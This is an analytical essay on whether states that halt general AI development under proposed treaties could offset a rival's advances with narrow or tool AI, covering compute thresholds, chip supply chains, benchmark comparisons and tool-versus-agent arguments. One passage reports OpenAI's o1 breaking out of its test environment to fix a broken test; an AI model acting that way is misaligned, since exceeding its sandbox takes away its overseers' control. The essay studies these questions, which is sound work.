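# Whether states that halt general AI could offset a rival's advances with tool AI

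## What would a halting state keep, and what could its rival build?

Several groups want governments to agree to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under their plans, states would stop building more capable general AI, the sort that handles many kinds of task. They would keep using the systems they already have and keep developing AI for particular jobs, such as predicting protein shapes or steering a car. If a state refuses to join and carries on building more capable general AI, can the states that stopped offset its advances with the AI they kept?

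In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. They acknowledge that members would forgo useful AI and that the United States would give up its lead. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but enforced nothing abroad, the next contender would probably need a couple of years to catch up. MIRI also concedes in its *Summary* of the draft (2026) that AI brings benefits and that states do not want to fall behind their rivals.

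A halting state is one that has stopped developing more capable general AI, alone or under an agreement. Its rival is a state outside the halt that continues developing it. The halting state offsets the rival's advantage if its strength in other technologies makes up for that advantage.

### Narrow systems, tools and agents

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre sorts AI by its autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Full artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have all three at or above the level of the best humans.

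The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) gives rough tests for autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system is strongly autonomous if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight. It is strongly general if it performs tasks it wasn't specifically trained for and can learn new ones. It is strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at what it does best. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, passes only the test for intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but not general. OpenAI's GPT-4 was general, but the institute rates it as neither strongly autonomous nor strongly intelligent.

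A narrow system is AI built for one task or field, and it may be superhuman there. A general agent can plan and carry out many kinds of task with little human direction.

"Tool AI" is harder to define. Aguirre uses the term for AI that remains a controllable instrument of human purposes and does not combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), instead defines it as AI "that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals". He includes autonomous driving and today's military AI, the latter because, he argues, commanders do not want to lose control of their technology. Because control is the deciding criterion, an agent that planned and acted for weeks would also qualify, provided people could show that they controlled it.

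Tegmark's definition of tool AI nearly eliminates the question of offsetting, because a halting state could in principle build any agent it had learned to control. A stricter definition is more useful, so tool AI here means AI, whether narrow or general, that people direct and control and that does not pursue open-ended goals on its own. The same general model can be a tool or an agent, depending on how people use it. It is a tool when a chemist asks it questions and decides what to do with the answers, but it works as a general agent when the chemist gives it a budget and a laboratory account and tells it to find a better battery by spring.

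### What the plans permit

Permitted AI is everything a halt lets its members use, and its extent varies widely between plans. The MIRI draft is the strictest about training. It measures training runs in floating-point operations (FLOP), the number of calculations a run uses.

Under the draft, no member may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must report the plan beforehand and open the code and data to supervised inspection. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be on site and approve the run in writing. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list, and the agreement's technical staff, the Coalition Technical Body, can order a pause if the model starts to look worrying. Runs below 10²² FLOP don't need permission.

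Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach the lower limit in roughly a week and the upper one in two years. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a run at the upper limit would cost around a million dollars. Aguirre cites an estimate that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is twenty times the level at which the ban begins.

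MIRI set the limits that low because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system needs. It would rather limit capabilities directly, but developers learn what a model can do only after training it. MIRI also imagined that a treaty would take effect one to two years after it proposed the limits, and the computation needed for a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year.

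A halting state would keep its pre-halt models, the general models that developers trained before the halt began, so the limits would not return it to the AI of 2022. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had published the weights of many such models, the numbers that make them work, so no treaty could stop people from running them. The draft instead caps further training at 10²³ FLOP, which is enough to adapt a pre-halt model to a new job but not to rebuild it. It is less clear how far members could improve the software around the model. The draft's definition of the methods behind frontier models leaves out prompting, since a prompt does not alter the weights, but its notes list better algorithms for running models among the research it would ban.

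Permitted AI is therefore wider than tool AI. The draft's numerical limits apply to training, so a pre-halt model that could already work as a general agent could keep doing so, unless its work was forbidden research. A later halt would leave its members with stronger pre-halt models but perhaps less freedom to use them. Scher and colleagues argue that once a model could cause a catastrophe simply by running, or could do much of the work of AI development, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new models. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously reach that point. Models have become much more capable since, and a treaty signed today might need to control use too.

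The draft would also have members ban or closely monitor research on better training methods for general AI, on ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and on more powerful or efficient AI chips. Members could freely pursue medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robotics for specific tasks, which the draft encourages. But the restriction on chip research applies to narrow AI too, so a halting state's drug-discovery models would run on roughly the generation of hardware that existed when the halt began. The two governments leading the agreement could also cap how many new chips anyone made each year. Progress in narrow AI would have to come mostly from better data, approved methods and knowledge of the field.

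The Coalition Technical Body may authorise exceptions to the limits, including runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses that its director judges safe. The United States and China can each veto such a decision, so each country's largest narrow projects would depend on the other's consent. That is awkward for projects with military value, even though the draft provides for lighter inspection at sensitive sites.

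Three biological models show where the limits take effect. Aguirre estimates that AlphaFold used a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, or 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. EvolutionaryScale reported 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the largest version of ESM3, its protein-design model. The largest version of Evo 2, the Arc Institute's DNA model, has 40 billion parameters and processed about 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code in training. The usual rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per letter, gives 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

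| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | A new run of that size under the MIRI draft | Size relative to Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | 2 × 10²⁰ | No permission needed | One five-millionth |
| ESM3 (largest) | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Needs an exception | About 1/930 |
| Evo 2 (largest) | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Needs an exception | About 1/450 |
| GPT-4 (general, for scale) | 2 × 10²⁵ | Over the ban | 1/50 |

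AlphaFold used a fiftieth of the training compute that would require approval, while ESM3 used seven per cent more than the ban allows. All of these models exist already, so members could keep running them and could train them further with up to 10²³ FLOP, but their successors would need an exception. A limit on FLOP applies regardless of how general a model is, so a large narrow model can exceed it. Aguirre observes that a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to drive itself reliably on the road, even though driving looks like a narrow task. This may be why MIRI lists driving among the likely exceptions.

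Aguirre's proposal allows much larger systems. He would cap training at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit, and running speed at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. He roughly estimates that a general model needs only 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to keep pace with a human handling text, so the speed cap is at least 10,000 times higher than such a model needs. Developers would have to report systems above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. The caps are a backstop against superintelligence, and he relies on licensing and liability law to keep companies away from full AGI. Anyone who built or ran a system high in all three properties would be liable for any harm it did, without proof of fault. The liability appendix to *Keep the Future Human* exempts several classes of system from that rule, including weak systems, narrow ones, and those trained and run at no more than a tenth of the caps. Aguirre would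 still put an expert virology system under stricter rules, even if it were narrow and passive.

A state that followed Aguirre could keep improving general AI for some time, so long as it did not also make it highly autonomous. He expects developers with a fixed amount of computation to use perhaps half of it on a general model and the rest on superhuman skill in a few fields. MIRI's limits would allow only a reduced version of this, with a pre-halt model as the base and at most 10²³ FLOP of specialised training on top. Aguirre's looser limits partly explain his confidence that a world without AGI would "lose surprisingly little". In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same essay, he denies that forgoing AGI compromises national security. Instead of a race, he wants a state programme on the scale of Apollo to build security mechanisms into chips, prove mathematically that features such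 as an off-switch work, rewrite existing software so that it is verifiably secure, and speed up science with AI.

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, is closer to MIRI's. The forum essay *Local detours on a narrow path* describes its opening phase as a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. Aguirre, who endorses the plan, says it would channel all frontier development through a single international body and use categorical prohibitions where he prefers graduated rules. He thinks it would take even more political will than his own plan. *A Narrow Path* also leaves room for tools. In the podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti, who leads ControlAI, speaks of keeping the benefits of AI as a tool for economic growth without creating a successor species.

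### A rival with chips and a rival without

How much a halting state would have to offset depends on which rival did not halt. The rival might be a major power with its own laboratories, data centres and chip industry, meaning China if the United States halts, or the United States if China does. It might also be a smaller state that has to buy its chips abroad.

MIRI's plan is designed to constrain states that must buy AI chips or the machines that make them. The agreement would include the United States, China and the countries that control the rest of the supply chain. Members would refuse by default to sell those chips or machines to any state that had not joined. This could work because the supply chain depends on so few firms. Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors used in them, and the Dutch company ASML is the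 only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce those processors. Two Korean firms and one American firm dominate the specialised memory.

An outsider's existing chips would wear out and become obsolete. It could still rent computing power inside the coalition, but inspectors would check that nobody used the rented chips for forbidden training. MIRI concludes, in a post on states that refuse to join, that a country without large numbers of chips could neither finish a frontier training run in reasonable time nor run existing high-end models at a competitive cost. The second limit may matter just as much for offsetting, because an outsider that stole an excellent general agent could run only a few copies of it, while the halting states ran their older models on most of the world's hardware.

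The barrier would weaken with time. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 4 × 10²³ after five years, less than half of MIRI's limit. That rate reflects the work of a whole field with abundant chips, so an isolated state would presumably progress more slowly. MIRI accepts that an outsider's research could eventually cancel the coalition's hardware advantage, but expects this to take many years. It worries more about researchers moving abroad, since only a small group of people can advance the frontier. Coalition members would forbid their citizens to assist banned research anywhere. If a state came close to superintelligence, members could escalate from sanctions to cyber operations and to seizing or disabling hardware.

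Little of this helps against a major power. MIRI describes China's attempts to reproduce each step of chip manufacture as slow, but China already makes some notable AI chips, and refusing to sell it more would delay it but not stop it. A halting state could face such a rival if it halted alone, or if the other power never signed the agreement, cheated or withdrew. The draft allows withdrawal on twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must help to neutralise its own chip clusters. MIRI also warns that states with their own hardware might abandon the agreement and race if they doubted that anyone could stop a project elsewhere.

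To reach a halt, Tegmark wants each country to adopt safety standards out of self-interest, and he expects the United States and China to cooperate only once both have done so. Whichever moved first would spend some time facing a major power that was still building general AI. The Future of Life Institute responds to the fear of being overtaken by arguing that uncontrollable AGI would endanger the country that built it more than any adversary would. Even if that is right, it gives no reason to think that tool AI could match a general system that its builder could control.

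### How much would be enough

A halting state could aim for parity, meaning capabilities roughly equal to the rival's. This is the most demanding standard, because the state would have to keep up in research, industry, cyber operations and weapons, or lead by enough in some of them to make up for falling behind in the others. MIRI does not promise parity, but Aguirre comes closer to doing so, at least for the benefits ordinary people want from AI.

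Sufficiency is a lower standard than equalling the rival. A state meets it by having enough capability to deter or withstand the rival, which is possible even with a smaller economy and slower laboratories. A state may meet the standard in some fields but not in others. For example, it could be secure against invasion but unable to keep intruders out of its power grid.

The most modest aim is to deny the rival a decisive strategic advantage, which Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, define as the ability to secure preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to sustain that position indefinitely. They doubt that AI would confer this advantage, because the leading state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level. That would require several difficult technical conditions to hold at once. A halting state could deny its rival this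 advantage and still lose markets, influence and even a limited war.

Patell and Guest write about adversaries who see that America has pulled ahead in AI, and a halting state would be in the adversaries' position. If its leaders came to believe that the rival was about to gain the power to end their country's independence, they might be tempted to attack first, even if they were wrong. Patell and Guest take some comfort in the possibility that adversaries expect to catch up later and so need reassurance only for a time. A halting state could not expect to catch up in general AI during the halt, which MIRI thinks might have to last for decades. Throughout that time, its permitted AI would have to remain good enough against a rival that kept developing general AI.

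## Can a narrow system match a general one at the same task?

Narrow systems beat general ones by a wide margin at some tasks, most clearly chess. In work that is mostly reading and writing, general models overtook the specialist systems of 2023 within months. In robotics, the two kinds are now close, and which does better depends on the test. The source of a halting state's narrow systems also matters, because developers make many such systems by adapting a general model.

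### What each kind of system gains

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Parameters and computation both cost money, and the builder of a narrow system spends all of that money on one task. Google DeepMind's chess network has only 270 million parameters, far fewer than general language models typically have, but according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), it plays at grandmaster level without searching through possible continuations. A small network also runs quickly on cheap hardware. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a robotics model that pinpoints when events happen with 91.3 per cent accuracy. That is close to the accuracy of much larger models, at a fraction of the computing cost and four times the speed, which a robot needs if it must react within a second.

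A narrow system is also easier to test. An engineer can try a part-sorting robot on every part it will handle, in the factory where it will work, but nobody can list everything people will ask a general agent to do. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, add that narrow systems may have fewer dangerous abilities and may be easier to verify. A state that halted general AI development because it feared losing control of AI would value both advantages.

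The main advantage of generality is transfer, where learning one task improves performance at others. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compares 21 general language models that control robots by writing code. Models that scored higher on coding tests usually controlled robots better too. The rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 means identical rankings.

A general model may also cope better with cases that nobody foresaw, since its training covered far more than the examples collected for one job. 虎嗅网's *具身智能等不来自己的“ChatGPT时刻”* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the robot industry, reports that the leading specialised robot models succeed more than 97 per cent of the time on fixed tests such as LIBERO, but do much worse on tests with different scenes. GO-2 scored 47.4 on VLABench, and Being-H0.5 succeeded 53.9 per cent of the time on RoboCasa. Those tests may also be harder,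 so the drop probably overstates how badly specialists handle surprises.

### Finance and medicine

In 2023 the financial-data company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters, from scratch on roughly equal amounts of financial and general text. Later that year, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, by Li, Chan and colleagues, compared it with general models. On chains of questions that required arithmetic on company reports, GPT-4 answered about 76 per cent correctly and BloombergGPT about 43 per cent. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out the names of people, places and organisations.

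Comparing BloombergGPT with GPT-4 does not isolate the effect of generality, because GPT-4 also used far more training compute. By the usual rule of thumb, BloombergGPT took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, a hundredth of the estimate for GPT-4. Under the MIRI draft, a state that halts general AI could train another BloombergGPT with the inspectors' approval, but not another GPT-4. A company can more easily justify a training run of GPT-4's size if it can sell the result to every industry, so in practice larger models tend to be more general.

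Google made Med-PaLM 2, a specialised medical model, by further training its general model PaLM 2 on medical material. It scored 86.5 per cent on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), by Nori, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft, then reported 90.2 per cent for GPT-4 without further medical training. The researchers added similar solved questions to the prompt, had the model write out its reasoning, and chose the most common answer from several runs with the options in different orders. A state that halted general AI could use the same prompting methods with the models it had before the halt.

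In these two fields, the most competent systems are general ones. Michaud and colleagues claimed in 2025 that this was true of every domain, but chess is an exception. A leaderboard snapshot from July 2026 shows how far general models had moved into professional work, ranking them on a banking benchmark and on GDPval, a test built from paid professional tasks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) notes that such rankings influence what organisations buy. None of this evidence covers the programs that read medical scans or execute trades, where a narrow system has a more sharply defined job. Exam results are also a poor measure of how well a system performs with patients.

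### Chess

Chess players and programs are rated on Elo scales, where a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten points for every one its opponent scores. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* gives the April 2026 ratings of the two best-known engines as 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero. DeepMind's small chess network reached 2895 against people playing fast games online, so its rating is on a different scale.

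General models have been far weaker. *LLM CHESS* (2025) reports games between language models and an engine with adjustable strength. The best model, OpenAI's o3, was rated about 758, well below a competent club player. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026), finishing about level over 20 games with a version of Stockfish limited to a rating of 2200. However, on each turn the experimenters gave it a list of candidate moves drawn from the engine's top 20. Even with that help, DeepSeek V3.2 lost heavily to Stockfish at 1320.

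If the 2200 setting and Stockfish's full rating were on the same scale, a 2200 player could expect to score about one point in 4,000 games against the full engine. The general models of late 2026 are stronger than those tested and may have closed some of this large gap.

The type of network seems to matter less than the data it is trained on. In *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025), a Llama language model trained on chess reached an estimated chess rating of 2630, compared with about 1750 for the general model GPT-3.5. Chess also suits narrow systems unusually well, because the rules never change, a program can play itself as often as computing power allows, and every game ends with an undisputed result. Predicting protein structures or the weather shares some of these features, but diplomacy and running a company share almost none.

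A rival can run Stockfish too, so chess does not show that a halting state could gain an advantage from specialist systems. But the history of "advanced chess", in which people play with engines' help, makes it doubtful that a general agent directing Stockfish would beat Stockfish alone. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* recounts how grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used engines to catch blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and people now contribute little beyond preparing openings. Once a specialist system is that strong, a more general intelligence may have little to add. A halting state would then match its rival at that task, however good the rival's general agents became.

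### Robotics

Robots are a harder case because the physical world varies more than a chessboard. In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest model for turning camera images and instructions into movements. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot took metal brackets from bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that the robot succeeded 96 per cent of the time. Another model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

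Two weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reported a test of general language models on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practiced each task for five episodes and could keep only the notes and code it had written. Artificial Analysis then scored it in ten scenes with new rooms, lighting and task details. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43.

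| | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Working car factories | Simulation |
| Task | Sorting metal brackets | Ten household and light industrial tasks |
| Preparation | A few weeks of further training | Five practice episodes per task |
| Evaluation episodes | Not disclosed | 100 |
| Success rate | 96% | 61% |

The two figures come from different kinds of test, so they don't show that the specialist is 50 per cent better. Google DeepMind's figure comes from one repetitive job after dedicated training. Apptronik, which makes the robot, had prepared for that job, and *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports its chief executive as saying that performance fell only slightly on the real line. GPT-6.2 Astra's figure is an average over very different tasks, so it depends on which tasks Artificial Analysis chose. The model scored 100 per cent at playing a toy piano, adding on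 an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart. Yet in 90 episodes across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

Comparisons on the same test are more informative, but their results conflict. In November 2026, general language models took first and second place on Playground's Robot Intelligence Index, ahead of every model designed for robots. Playground, which evaluates robot models for their developers, puts the odds at about 100 to 1 that GPT-6.2 Astra will outscore π0, the best robot model on its index two years earlier. Dedicated models are still improving, but more slowly.

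新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated contest between specialised robot models and four slightly older general models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The general models did much better at following instructions and understanding space, but all four finished behind a specialist called Paimon at manipulation tasks such as opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. One model recognised a pot but gripped it badly, then lifted it properly once instructed to hold the handles.

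*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with a classical control system on a physical two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts at the harder object-selection test, and the classical system in 30 per cent. The result comes from a company that sells AI training data and evaluations, and the classical system is an older kind of specialist than the neural networks in the other comparisons. GPT-6 Astra's performance also depended on how much control it had. It succeeded in 25 per cent of attempts at an easier test when it could only choose from a menu of ready-made movements.

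Narrow systems keep a clear advantage in speed and cost. Playground reports that on one set of real-robot tasks, the best general model finishes only a tenth of the hardest ones, and each success takes about 30 minutes and $115 in computing charges. A car factory could not use such a robot. Both figures would fall quickly if the model failed less often, and Playground projects about three minutes and $12 per success within a year if the pace of improvement since September continues. That projection assumes a trend based on three months of results will last another twelve.

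### Do all abilities rise together?

If general models improve at everything at once, a halting state would need many separate specialists to keep up with one rival system. Evidence of such broad improvement comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds by combining many tests into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which gives each model a capability number, C, and each test a difficulty, D, on the same scale. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve, in its simplest form 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where a sets how steeply the score rises. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score about half.

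One number per model predicts benchmark scores well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* breaks the same data into independent components, the largest of which accounts for about half of the variation. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for tests in different categories.

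Part of this pattern arises because newer models are better at nearly everything, so scores on any two tests will seem correlated when the models span several years. Zhu measured the effect with 12 benchmarks on the July 2026 leaderboard. Across the 96 model versions with complete scores, one factor accounted for 74.5 per cent of the variation that the tests had in common. Release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. After Zhu removed the date trend, the factor's share fell to about 60 per cent, but it was still dominant.

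Zhu also hid one test at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For the four tests of economically useful work, three factors gave better predictions than one under simple linear methods, but worse predictions under methods based on decision trees. Models seem to differ slightly in ways other than overall strength.

A system does not need general ability to excel at one task, as Stockfish shows in chess. The common factor cannot show otherwise, because the data behind it contain only general models. Equal steps on the index also do not stand for equal steps in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the spacing of the scores depends on the statistical model. We therefore could not tell from a rival's ten-point lead how much more it could do.

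Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance at apparently unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance at all of them. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and the scores rise together only because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay for work on all the abilities.

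A halting state would do much worse if one investment in general AI improved many abilities at once than if each ability had to be developed separately. In the first case, its rival would get better weapons design, logistics and medicine from the same investment, while the halting state paid for each one separately. In the second, the rival would also have to pay for each one, and the halting state could spend its money on the few abilities that mattered most to its security.

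Some evidence supports the contingent world. Epoch AI found a second, weaker component in its data, on which Anthropic's Claude models stood out as good at acting on computers but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the benefits had not spread to every other skill. Robot control is a newer example. Playground's rating for robot control rose by 317 points between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which multiplies the odds of winning by about six, while the average coding percentile rose only from 79 to 86. Playground suspects that the developers trained the newer model specifically for robots, though it cannot confirm this from public results. If that is right, much of even the leading generalist's lead over robot specialists came from specialised training.

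### Why a narrow skill may need broad training

Michaud and colleagues investigated why a developer might have to train broadly to get one narrow skill. They gave small neural networks strings of 64 ones and zeros, preceded by four switches. Each switch corresponded to its own hidden set of four positions in the string. When one switch was on, the network had to decide whether the number of ones in that set was odd or even. When all four were on, it had to do this for all 16 positions together, which was the narrow skill the researchers wanted.

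They first trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four simple problems and the combined one. Within two billion examples, 27 of the 40 learned the combined problem, typically after no more than 200 million. They then trained 40 networks on the combined problem alone, again with up to two billion examples, and none learned it. The networks that succeeded had typically trained on about 40 million examples of the combined problem, a fiftieth as many as the networks trained on it alone.

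The number of possible combinations may explain this. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four positions from 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. A network that has already found the four small sets only has to combine four answers, while one trained on the combined problem gets almost no sign of progress until it has nearly the whole solution. Michaud and colleagues propose that the first layer of the network solves the simple problems and the second combines them. Networks with only one hidden layer learned more slowly, and 19 of 40 succeeded, which is consistent with this proposal.

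Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and point out that a self-driving car does not need to read a large library of text. No one knows how many valuable skills have this layered structure. Mathematics and programming plausibly do, since students learn them in stages. Broad training has also helped language models a great deal in both fields.

A state that already has a general model can try to make a narrow one from it. The simplest method is pruning, which removes parts of the network and retrains the rest on the chosen task. Michaud and colleagues pruned a network that reads handwritten digits, keeping only its ability to read even digits, and Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, keeping its skill with Python code. They compared pruning with training a small network from scratch and with distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one. Pruning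 did better than both. For a given size and amount of training data, the pruned language model predicted Python text more accurately.

Pruning was less good at removing unwanted skills. Skills are spread through a network, so the part that handles Python is not in one place. Removing random pieces worked about as well as removing the pieces that seemed least relevant to Python. In the researchers' experiments with ones and zeros, cutting a network down to one skill often left enough of another for it to recover partly with a little retraining. Adding a training penalty that pushed the network to use fewer neurons removed the second skill in the network where they tested it. They did not check what else the pruned language model could still do. A halting state could probably make smaller and cheaper tools this way, but it could not assume that a pruned model was narrow enough to be safe.

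### What a halt would do to the tools

These experiments suggest a weakness in the plan to halt general AI while continuing to improve tools. Michaud and colleagues observe that a model for a particular domain is usually a general model with extra training. Examples include Med-PaLM 2 and Google DeepMind's robot models, which began in 2025 as an adaptation of its general model Gemini 2.0. Developers can improve such a product by finding better data for its task or by replacing the underlying general model with a newer one. A halt on general models would rule out the second option. In medicine, progress in general models was enough to erase a specialist model's lead within a year.

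If one of a halting state's pre-halt models already had the skill the state wanted, the further training that the MIRI draft allows might well be enough, and pruning could reduce the compute needed to run the result. If the skill was missing and could be learned only from broad data, the state would need a new training run much like a general model's, even though it wanted only a narrow product, and the draft's limits would apply. Aguirre's plan would restrict tools much less, because the general models they are built on could keep improving up to its higher limits.

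A halt would barely affect some narrow systems, such as Stockfish and AlphaFold, because they aren't built on a general model. Other tools would stop improving but remain good enough, because their tasks leave limited room for improvement. If a robot already places 96 of every 100 brackets correctly, a better base model would add little, and a rival's robot could place at most four more correctly. When the two sides' systems compete directly, however, the standard rises whenever the rival improves. In those contests, a halting state would most need narrow systems that don't rely on a general model, or else a pre-halt model with enough unused ability to keep adapting throughout the halt.

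## What does an autonomous agent add to a tool used by people?

A general model can suggest a plan to a person or carry out the plan itself. As Gwern recounts, Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of tool AI, argued in the early 2010s that these two uses differ by a single step. Both begin by calculating which action would best serve some aim. A tool then explains the result to a person, while an agent takes the action. Google Maps scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and a self-driving car would also drive that route.

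Gwern argues that a halting state that kept strictly to tools would lose far more than an agent's ability to take the last step. Losing only that ability would matter very little, because people could take the step themselves.

### Acting and learning

Customers and armies want results, such as reaching a destination, and directions are only a substitute. Gwern expects that once an agent can deliver the result about as well as a person with a tool, some users will prefer the agent and competition will push the rest to follow.

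Agents also get better at acting by practising. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, which brought it to a professional level. It became superhuman by playing against itself and learning from its wins and losses, which took it into positions that were not in its human games. Robots need practice for a similar reason. A record of random arm movements would contain almost no successful grips, but a robot that keeps refining its best attempt will eventually produce some.

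Gwern's less obvious claim is that agents are better at learning in general, because choosing what to study is also an action. Suppose an engineer wants to know the temperature at which a material fails, to the nearest of a thousand steps. Testing at random temperatures would take about a thousand tests. A system that always tests halfway between the highest temperature the material has survived and the lowest at which it has failed needs about ten, since ten halvings divide a range into 1,024 parts. The number of tests needed to reduce the error to ε is proportional to 1/ε if they are random and to log(1/ε) if they are well chosen. Gwern finds similar gains when a system chooses its training examples, the time it spends on a hard problem, or the design of its own network.

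Finally, an agent should be able to do anything a tool can, because it can always choose not to act. Gwern concedes that this holds only if the agent has had enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Agents are also harder to build and can take much more computation to train.

A halting state could still use many of these methods to build narrow systems, wherever the halt allowed it. A network that picks its own training examples is acting only in a technical sense, and the finished product may do nothing except answer questions. But a state that kept strictly to tools would lose the learning that comes from long, unsupervised action in the world.

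Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward, has mattered a great deal, but more in some fields than in others. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits it with gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to appear, as in choosing a new research direction.

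Training that makes a system more effective may also make it harder to keep as a tool. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online resources for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective, since longer tasks demand more initiative. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. A state that halted late, when its models were already strong, might have to restrain them before it could use them as tools.

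### Many services instead of one agent

People value AI for services such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, and no single service needs every ability. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) concludes that many bounded systems could together do whatever a general agent could.

In an engineering design project under Drexler's scheme, one system discusses with the client what to build, and another turns the answers into technical specifications. Others propose, simulate and score designs, and then people choose among them. If no existing system can do some part of the job, a development service builds one that can. The scheme includes agents with stable, limited jobs, but Drexler sees no practical need for a single agent that modifies itself and pursues broad goals of its own.

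Drexler also argues that human control need not slow research down. People cause delays when they take part in each step of the work, but they can instead set objectives, judge results and watch for danger while the machines keep working. He expects AI to take direct control of missile guidance and fast trading, where speed can decide who wins. But leaders usually have time to think about strategy, and an AI able to make an excellent decision could instead offer them a set of excellent options.

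Developers in 2026 divide large jobs among teams of AI agents, but these are often copies of a single general model rather than the separate specialists Drexler pictured. That could make the work less safe, because Drexler's scheme relies on independent systems to check one another, and he considers diversity among them essential. Copies of one model may miss the same errors, so they would probably be weaker checkers.

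The main difficulty for a halting state is that Drexler's model depends on automated AI research. He expects development services to keep improving AI technology, including their own. The MIRI draft would ban or closely monitor much of that research. A halting state could organise its AI as Drexler suggests, but would have to work mostly with the abilities its AI already had. His argument gives good reason to think that tools could match agents built with the same technology, but much less reason to think that old tools could match new agents.

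### Where the intelligence comes from

The computer scientist Boaz Barak separates intelligence from agency. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* and his replies to readers, he argues that a language model gains most of its intelligence by predicting the next piece of text in a fixed collection. Developers then use a little further training or some instructions to turn the predictor into a chatbot or a trading agent. He attributed 99.9 per cent of the computation behind GPT-3.5 to the predictor. Training a large model takes so many small adjustments that the model could not act and wait for a result before each one.

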